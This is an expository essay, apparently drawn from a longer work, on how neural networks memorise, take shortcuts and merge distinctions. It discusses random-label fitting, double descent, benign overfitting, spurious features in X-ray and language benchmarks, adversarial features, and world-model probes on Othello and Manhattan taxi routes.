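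The researchers did not adjust the training settings for this, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. Networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure static. A perfect training score is therefore almost worthless as evidence of understanding, since the same network gets one whether or not there is anything to understand. Freeborn suggests that researchers who argue over whether networks memorise or generalise are often arguing about understanding in different terms.

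These labels take little room to store. A random choice among ten categories carries 3.3 bits, so the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images come to about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for its own transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, so the figure varies with the model and the method.

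At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes, a small fraction of the text that such models usually train on. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised their data until they reached capacity. When the datasets grew beyond that point, the models memorised less and began to generalise. This fits the argument from compression, because a model that cannot store everything has to find rules, though 450 megabytes is still enough to store a great many individual errors.

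### Double descent

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, which is known as double descent. Textbooks used to teach only the first two stages: error falls because the model can capture more of the pattern, then rises because it starts to capture noise. They concluded that a model that fits noisy training data perfectly will predict badly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the second fall by training models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, just enough to fit every example, and a model of that size could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

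The regression example has a second descent too. Once there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact error of this choice. With p features, where p is at least n + 2 and all the relevant features are included, it is

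S(1 − n/p) + σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)),

where S is the variance that the relevant features contribute. With S = 3, σ² = 1, 200 examples and ten relevant features as before, the errors are as follows.

| Total features | Expected test error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 150 | 4.06 |
| 190 | 22.1 |
| 199 to 201 | infinite |
| 250 | 5.68 |
| 475 | 3.47 |
| 2,000 | 3.81 |

With about 200 features, the learner has almost no choice in how to fit all the examples, and reproducing the noise may require enormous weights. With 475 features, there are many ways to fit them, and the learner can choose one with small weights, which reduces the effect of the noise. But it also captures the signal less well, because it shifts some of the weight from relevant features to irrelevant ones. In this example, the error in the second descent stays far above the 1.05 achieved with the ten relevant features alone. Extra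 features help most when nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

### When memorised noise does little harm

In some cases a model can fit all the noise and still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest-weights solution. There must be many more unimportant directions in the data than training examples, and the data must vary very little along each of them. Up to a constant factor, the noise then adds

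σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the error, where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of faint ones.

Suppose we replace the 140 irrelevant features with 20,000 others, each with a variance of 0.0005. The expression gives an extra error of 10/200 + 200/20,000, or 0.06. A rough direct calculation that also counts a slight distortion of the signal gives about 0.07. The model reproduces all 200 noisy answers exactly, yet it predicts almost as well as a regression on the ten relevant features alone.

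This works because each training example has its own combination of values on the 20,000 faint features. The model can correct its answer for one example by giving tiny weights to that combination. A new input has a different combination, so the noise is still in the model but has almost no influence on the new prediction.

It is unclear how far this explains large neural networks. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that even in linear regression the effect generally disappears if the true relation is not linear in the features. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory as far less developed outside linear regression. Still, the linear case shows that a model can be good despite fitting noisy data perfectly.

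### Correct rules and memorised errors in the same network

Researchers have recently looked inside networks that learned a rule and memorised exceptions to it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% (roughly 2,000) had wrong answers. The trained models answered new sums almost perfectly and reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers from training. A test on new sums would not have revealed these memorised errors.

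The model still did much of the addition on the mislabelled sums before overriding the result. Early in training, it answered these sums correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers, and it switched to the false ones only later. Du and colleagues then read the finished model's intermediate layers as if each were the last. On the mislabelled sums, the third of its four layers gave the correct first digit about half the time and the false one about 10% of the time. The final layer gave the false digit almost every time.

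With much more noise, wrong labels can hide a rule that the network has learned. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. In the most extreme case, 80% of the training labels were wrong, and the network seemed to have failed to learn the rule. But when they plotted each neuron's weights against the numbers from 0 to 112, they found a regular wave mixed with irregular variation. When they kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the network was almost perfect on new sums. The part they removed still reproduced many of the wrong labels but was of little use for new sums.

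The unfiltered network had learned more than its low score suggested. The near-perfect score of Du and colleagues' model was also misleading, because that model had memorised 2,000 errors. It is debatable whether the unfiltered network understood addition, since Freeborn requires the working system itself to derive the right answers. The filter also depended on knowing what a correct solution looks like. When Liu and Lu tried a more general method, which separated the neurons that generalise from those that memorise, accuracy improved by less. If nobody knows the rule for a task, a solution in the network's weights might well go unnoticed.

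Disagreement between networks can be a sign of memorisation, and developers can measure it without knowing the rule or the correct answers. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. With true labels, the networks largely agreed about new images. With random labels, they all learned the same training answers, but they grew more confident on new images and increasingly disagreed about them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks that had all picked up the same misleading feature would also agree.

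## Spurious features that predict well until conditions change

A spurious feature, which researchers also call a shortcut, improves a learner's predictions and fails only when conditions change. It predicts the answer in the training distribution, so it also predicts the answer in any test set from the same source. One example is the actors' names that GPT-2 used to classify film reviews. An irrelevant feature, by contrast, makes predictions worse, and a test on new examples will usually reveal the damage.

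### Two cues for one label

Suppose a system has to tell cows from camels in blurred photographs, half of which show cows. The animal's outline, the core cue, indicates the right animal 80% of the time, wherever the photograph comes from. The background, the spurious cue, indicates the right animal 95% of the time in the training photographs, because most of the cows stood on grass and most of the camels on sand. For each kind of animal, the two cues' errors are independent.

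The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p contributes ln(p/(1 − p)) in favour of the animal it indicates, which is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the outline and ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for the background. When the cues agree, the animal they indicate has a probability of 98.7%. When they disagree, the animal indicated by the background has a probability of 82.6%. The best possible predictor for these photographs therefore always chooses the animal indicated by the background, and the outline affects only its confidence.

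The table compares a system that uses only the background with one that uses only the outline. Each keeps the probabilities it learned in training, and the loss is in bits per photograph.

| Photographs | Background: accuracy | Background: loss | Outline: accuracy | Outline: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 95% | 0.29 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Background random | 50% | 2.20 | 80% | 0.72 |
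| Background reversed (right 5% of the time) | 5% | 4.11 | 80% | 0.72 |

The argument from compression doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the shortcut also gives the shorter description of the training labels. The description becomes long only in new places, where it takes far more than the one bit per label that guessing needs.

A system that uses both cues has a training loss of 0.23 bits per photograph. If a system already relies on the background, learning to recognise outlines reduces its loss by only 0.06 bits, compared with 0.28 bits if it didn't use the background, so the shortcut removes most of the training incentive to learn outlines.

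If the benchmark photographs come from the same places as the training set and the pass mark is 90%, a system that identifies animals by the background passes and one that identifies them by their outline fails. A pass is then evidence against the system recognising animals by their shape (a likelihood ratio below 1).

### Why training favours shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered failures of this kind from image recognition, language processing and game playing, and argued that they share a cause. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance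 when position no longer indicated the shape.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The shape rule fits no better than the other two, although it is the one people expect. The network learned the position rule because of its inductive bias. This type of network has separate weights for every position in the image, which makes position easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

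Training also tends to settle on the simplest of several rules that fit about equally well, which is called simplicity bias. A network can detect grass by its colour and texture more easily than it can detect a cow by its outline. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual loss for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

Simplicity bias can also help when the intended rule is the simple one. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic modulo 97. A model could compute the last number from the middle expression, which takes one operation, or from the opening expression, which takes two. Without noise, both routes are always accurate, and the models used the middle expression. They kept using it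 when it contained a few errors, even though skipping it would have given a slightly lower loss. They began to ignore it only when the errors passed a threshold, which was higher when the opening expression was more complicated. By the same logic, a model might favor a simple shortcut over a core cue that is slightly more accurate.

Developers rarely notice this because their test sets usually contain the same shortcut. Collecting more photographs from the same places doesn't help, because the background still predicts the correct label 95% of the time.

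Animal psychologists ran into the same difficulty long ago. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but the rats were in fact smelling the paint. Under a rule called Morgan's Canon, psychologists don't credit an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one explains its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues propose that machine learning researchers likewise shouldn't credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its success. This is a sensible default, but only until someone runs a better test.

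### Shortcuts in X-rays and text

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports one such test, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays counted as positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals but 0.815 in Indiana.

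A rule that ignored the image and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients for pneumonia risk had an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the correct hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within a single hospital, where the rule can't tell patients apart, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

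Zech and colleagues tested whether the network was using the difference between hospitals by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group. They varied only how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
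| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the network's score rose on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and fell on X-rays from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there were positive, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut. The original network had still learned something about pneumonia, since 0.815 is far better than guessing. Its score of 0.931 reflected knowledge of both medicine and hospitals, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

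Language models of the same period relied so heavily on a shortcut that some scored close to zero on a test where the shortcut gave wrong answers. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. Models could have learned this rule from MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs. Among the pairs in which all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the rule was right for 2,158 and wrong for 261, an accuracy of 89%.

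McCoy and colleagues built a test named HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs from each. The rule works for half of the pairs and fails for the other half. It fails, for example, because "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right when the rule worked. When it failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. One of the four, BERT, was then among the best language models and scored 84% on MNLI itself.

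The sentences are somewhat tricky for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves of the test (75% and 77%), so they were not using the rule.

BERT got none of the sentence pairs right when the only difference was that the subject and object had swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet other experiments had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. It probably had the information it needed, but training on MNLI had not led it to use that information for inference. On Freeborn's account, this is a failure of derivation, which would have been easy to mistake for a lack of grammatical information.

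*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports similar failures in fake news detection. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on an Urdu collection of articles called Ax-to-Grind, where it was 92.9% accurate. On a second Urdu collection, Notri-Fact, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake, although only half were, and its accuracy fell to 50.1%. When the model was instead trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind, it was 77.3% accurate.

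Haroon blames the length of the articles. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, whereas both kinds average at least 160 in Notri-Fact. A model that had learned "long means fake" would call nearly everything in Notri-Fact fake, as this one did. The explanation fits, but Haroon's own check doesn't settle whether it is right. Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words reduced accuracy on that collection only to 92.2%, so the model did not need the full difference in length to do well. It would have been more informative to train a model on the shortened articles and test it on Notri-Fact.

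The English results suggest a different shortcut. On a collection called ISOT, XLM-RoBERTa scored 100%, but so did two simple classifiers that only weigh words and word pairs, so the test probably doesn't require much judgement about truth. All the real articles in ISOT come from the news agency Reuters, and a classifier can succeed by recognising its house style. On another English collection, the model trained on ISOT was 50.1% accurate.

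Sarcasm detection had the lower score on its own benchmark but transferred better to a new source. A model trained on forum posts was 78.7% accurate on new forum posts and 64.0% accurate on tweets.

### When a model has a shortcut but does not need it

In all of these studies, somebody had trained the model on the flawed collection itself. Today's large language models learn mainly from general text and often take a benchmark without special training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them in November 2026 by damaging the questions. They removed all the nouns from a pair of sentences, for instance, or shuffled the words, which often leaves a human reader unable to answer. They then measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

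R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance).

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs, where guessing gives 33.3%. Without nouns it scored roughly 72%, keeping 70% of its advantage over guessing. The systems that answer directly, including an older one trained on the task, kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers deliberately tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Model size made little difference. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but a single model tested on 400 questions per task is weak evidence.

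A model might do well on damaged questions because it had memorised the originals. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public training data for the benchmark's texts and found that accuracy held up no better on questions whose source texts appeared there than on the others. They also wrote 368 new questions based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as a "not" or "never" in the second sentence when it contradicts the first.

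Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style questions (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, removing words like "not" and "never", the models kept more of it on the cue-free questions (62–74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42–59%). The researchers did not run this second version on Grok 4.7. A shortcut that depends on small function words explains both results, whereas memorisation cannot, because the questions were new.

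But the same models answered 93–98% of the cue-free questions correctly when the sentences were intact. They could use the cues when little else was left, but they didn't depend on them. In 2019, by contrast, BERT failed as soon as its shortcut did. The newer result also exposes a weakness in the reasoning behind Morgan's Canon. Success on a benchmark that a shortcut can solve is poor evidence that a model understands, but that doesn't make it evidence that the model lacks understanding. The new questions were easier than MNLI, however, and most answers were checked by only one volunteer each.

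A model can also keep its score on damaged questions by using knowledge it already has. On yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, six models kept 64–89% of their advantage without any of the passage that was supposed to contain the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign of cues or memorised questions there, and think the models used general biomedical knowledge.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by removing it from the input and checking whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks, for example, whether the second sentence contains "never". A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label. Another model then edits sentences to remove the pattern without changing the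 correct answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probabilities change.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that this procedure found in MNLI, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. Neither model relied on one pattern that combined "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, even though it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. In film reviews, several words correlated strongly with the verdict, but removing them barely changed the predictions. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't establish that a model uses it. The measured effects are upper bounds, because an edit may change more than the intended pattern.

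### Predictive features that people cannot see

Research on adversarial examples shows that a feature can reflect a real pattern even if no person would use it, so that alone doesn't make it spurious. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Many researchers treated such errors as flaws in the classifier, caused by quirks of its training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the classifier is often responding to real patterns.

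They treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that on average it points towards the right class. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst change δ from a permitted set:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

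A useful feature that fails this stricter condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds alike.

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10 and gave each a random new label. They altered each photograph very slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it the new label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look exactly like a dog, and a person would think nearly all the pictures were mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures with the new labels and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

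The new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet the network still reached 43.7%. Earlier, a network trained on random labels had scored no better than chance on new photographs. The new network's labels looked just as arbitrary to a person, but they matched faint patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help identify what the photographs show.

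*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, so some of these patterns may be less alien than they seem. Not every adversarial example depends on a useful feature, however. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network.

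So "spurious" has to mean that a feature's predictive success is unstable, not that the feature looks strange to people. The background in the cow photographs is easy to see, but it stops predicting the label in a new country. A faint pattern in the pixels may hold for every photograph anyone is likely to take and fail only when somebody tampers with the image. Whether that pattern is spurious depends on whether the system will face tampering. Freeborn's test for memorisation depends on the same kind of judgement. Ilyas and colleagues likewise conclude that robustness, as people define it, requires building human assumptions into training.

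In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether these features are proper objects of scientific study or only by-products of the way networks process images. Even a by-product can be informative. A lens flare in a photograph comes from light interacting with the camera, but someone who knows how flares arise can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, a predictive feature that nobody can interpret can still be useful, but people cannot tell when to trust it until they know what produces it. This complicates testing for understanding in the working sense, because a network might track a real regularity that people have no concept for, and anyone using a test built around human concepts would then dismiss its success as a trick.

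### Remedies and what they need to know

Developers who know about the shortcut can remove its advantage. In the pneumonia study, giving both hospitals the same proportion of pneumonia cases eliminated the gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar patients. It also lowered the score on familiar patients from 0.899 to 0.739, so a team choosing by that score would have rejected the better network.

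Adding counterexamples works in a similar way. In the cow example, suppose a fraction w of the training photographs comes from places where the link between background and label is reversed. The background then predicts the label correctly with probability 0.95 − 0.9w, which falls below the outline's 80% once w exceeds one sixth. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, half of which broke the word-overlap rule. The added pairs reduced the rule's accuracy on overlapping training pairs from 89% to about 53%, and most of the models then did very well on HANS.

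The repair partly taught BERT another shortcut. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT handled some of them but scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply the second sentence. The added pairs had included many passives with the answer "no", and BERT had apparently learned to answer "no" to passives.

UNMASK reduces the need to know the shortcut in advance, because training can balance groups defined by the patterns it discovers. The best of several balancing methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, still much closer to guessing than to the linguists' 97%. A different method worked best for detecting abusive comments, where it raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, but it did nothing useful for inference. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that their procedure cannot find shortcuts in topic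 or style, which no simple test on the text can express, so it might well miss the Reuters house style.

Another family of methods looks for features whose relation to the answer stays the same across several environments, such as countries or hospitals. The best known is invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It seeks an internal representation for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training environment.

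Suppose the cow photographs come from two countries. The background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other, while the outline does so 80% of the time in both. A learner trained on the pooled photographs will rely on the background. A learner that uses only features that are equally accurate in both countries will rely on the outline instead, and it doesn't need any information about what grass is to do so. It will be less accurate in those two countries, but still 80% accurate in a third where the background is useless.

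This approach works without knowing the shortcut in advance, but someone has to record where each photograph came from, and the background's accuracy has to differ between those places. If the background were right 95% of the time in both countries, it would look even more trustworthy than the outline. The method can also reject a good feature. If one country used sharper cameras, the outline might be right 90% of the time there and 80% in the other, and a strict learner would discard it along with the background.

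For the X-rays, comparing patients only within each hospital would make the hospital's identity useless as a clue, but other shortcuts would remain. Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). They also mention chest tubes, a shortcut that may work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often also show a tube. A network that relies on the tube could pass a test of stability across any number of hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who has no tube yet. To rule this out, developers would have to know that the system is meant for untreated patients and test it on them.

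## Lossy generalisation and the distinctions a predictor can discard

A predictor can also fail by leaving out something its users later need. Every rule that covers new cases leaves out some of the differences between them. Addition is the same whether the numbers count coins or cattle, and a road map usually omits the height of the hills. Dropping detail lets a short rule replace a long table, so it matters which details a system drops. A road map that omits hill heights may suit a driver well but lead a cyclist up a very steep climb.

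Lossy generalisation means learning a rule that merges different cases when the training task did not reward telling them apart. Unlike a shortcut, which fails at its original task when conditions change, a lossy rule may never fail at that task. Its errors appear only when someone asks a different question about the same subject.

### Five positions on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this happens. An agent moves along a line of five positions, numbered from left to right. It starts at position 1, and at each step it moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays. It cannot move left from position 1 or right from position 5. The training data are sequences of 100 moves, with each move chosen at random from the legal ones. The system is given only the moves and has to predict the next one.

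| Position | Legal next moves | Is LL legal? | Is RR legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, R | no | yes |
| 2 | L, stay, R | no | yes |
| 3 | L, stay, R | yes | yes |
| 4 | L, stay, R | yes | no |
| 5 | L, stay | yes | no |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves, so distinguishing them does not improve the prediction of the next move, even though they allow different two-move sequences. A predictor can reach the lowest possible loss, about 1.40 bits per move in a long sequence, if each prediction depends only on whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Ignoring position altogether would give a loss of about 1.58 bits per move.

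Three groups are not enough, however, to keep track of the agent. If it is somewhere between the ends and moves left, it may or may not have reached position 1. A system that carries only a summary from one step to the next therefore has to store the exact position. A transformer can avoid this because it can look back at all the earlier moves and recount them.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, make this point about transformers in general. They call a summary b of the history a belief state if it is as useful as the history itself for predicting everything that follows:

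P(future | b) = P(future | history).

On the line, the agent's position is a belief state. The three groups satisfy the equation for the next move but not for the whole future. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer forms a belief state, because the transformer can always attend to the original tokens.

### What makes two histories equivalent

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that identifies the distinctions a full account of the rules must keep. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. On the line, RR and RRRL are equivalent because both end at position 3. If any continuation is legal after only one of two histories, they lead to different states. When the number of groups of equivalent histories is finite, the smallest machine that can follow the rules has exactly one state for each group. The line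 therefore needs five states, although the legal next moves alone distinguish only three.

The difference may take much longer to appear. On a line with 101 positions, every sequence of fewer than 50 moves is legal from both position 50 and position 51. Fifty moves to the left are legal from position 51, but the last of them is illegal from position 50.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that perfect next-step prediction would be enough to recover all the states. A continuation is legal exactly when each of its steps is legal, so a system that identifies the legal next steps after every possible history also identifies the legal continuations of every length.

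A system may suggest legal moves almost perfectly without having learned anything about the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose a system always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever moves came before. If the board has 1,000 rows, all its suggested moves are legal in more than 99% of states because a column is rarely full, but the system has no information about how many discs any column contains.

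### The inductive bias probe

A trained model's inductive bias shows in how it generalises from a few new examples. The 2025 study uses this to test which distinctions a model has learned. The researchers specify the states the model should have learned and give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled histories, then have it label others. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the same trained model each time.

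Suppose position 3 has the label 1 and the examples include RR. A model that generalises by position should also give RRRL the label 1. If the examples include nothing about position 2, neither label for it is wrong, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. Let m(x) be the label that the fine-tuned model gives to history x. The two measures are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state),

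distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 is what an uninformative model would score. Both measures are necessary because a model that gives every history the same label perfectly matches histories that lead to the same state, but fails to distinguish histories that lead to different states.

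They applied the probe to the line and to Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Different boards can therefore allow the same next moves.

The study compared the transformer and four other types of model. RNNs and LSTMs are older networks that carry a fixed-size memory from step to step, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that do something similar. The table's last two columns group pairs of different Othello boards by whether the two boards allow the same next moves.

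| Model | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing | Same next moves | Different next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

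Before fine-tuning, every model's top prediction was legal every time on the line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello, so the ordinary test barely distinguished the models. The transformer did worst on the line, as one would expect from a model that can recount its moves. All five models were worse at separating Othello boards or line positions that allow the same next moves, so they tended to merge cases that next-step prediction doesn't require them to separate.

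In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the whole Othello board. It often got some of the discs wrong, but its board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. A disc can have the wrong colour without changing the legal moves if no possible capture depends on it. The model had recovered enough of the board for the task it was originally trained on.

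Training on Othello games even seems to have encouraged this merging. A transformer that learned the random labels without that training scored 0.84 for distinguishing boards, while the Othello-trained one scored 0.62. The two scored about the same for respecting boards.

Other results in the same study suggest that the models had learned a good deal about the board. After fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The Othello probe was narrow, since all its histories were drawn from 210 ten-move sequences that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues also got poor results from a model of planetary orbits, though fine-tuning may alter what the probe measures. The probe shows which distinctions a model tends to use when it has few examples, and the model may contain others.

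### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The 2024 study had already raised such doubts using a street map. It turned New York taxi journeys into sequences that give an origin, a destination and then a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The study trained some transformers on the shortest routes, others on shortest routes varied slightly to imitate traffic, and others on random walks.

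All the models scored very well on ordinary tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. The researchers then ran two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode idea. In the compression test, they took two rides that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, sampled 30 of the model's continuations after one ride, and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The distinction test checked whether the model recognised continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

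| Training rides | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The detours were legal, and a driver with a map could have recovered from them. For the models trained on shortest paths, replacing one turn in a hundred with a detour caused about a third to a half of the rides to fail.

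Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

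The compression test is strict, because one rejected continuation out of 30 counts as a failure. If rejections were independent and equally common everywhere, a rejection rate of only 2.3% would lower the score to 50%. The length of the continuations also mattered, as the model trained on random walks scored 100% with one-step continuations.

The researchers found a similar pattern in the language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on a compression test that used different clues with the same implications.

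### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best evidence on the other side comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. The model received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%.

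Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. It got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% when it read a network with random weights.

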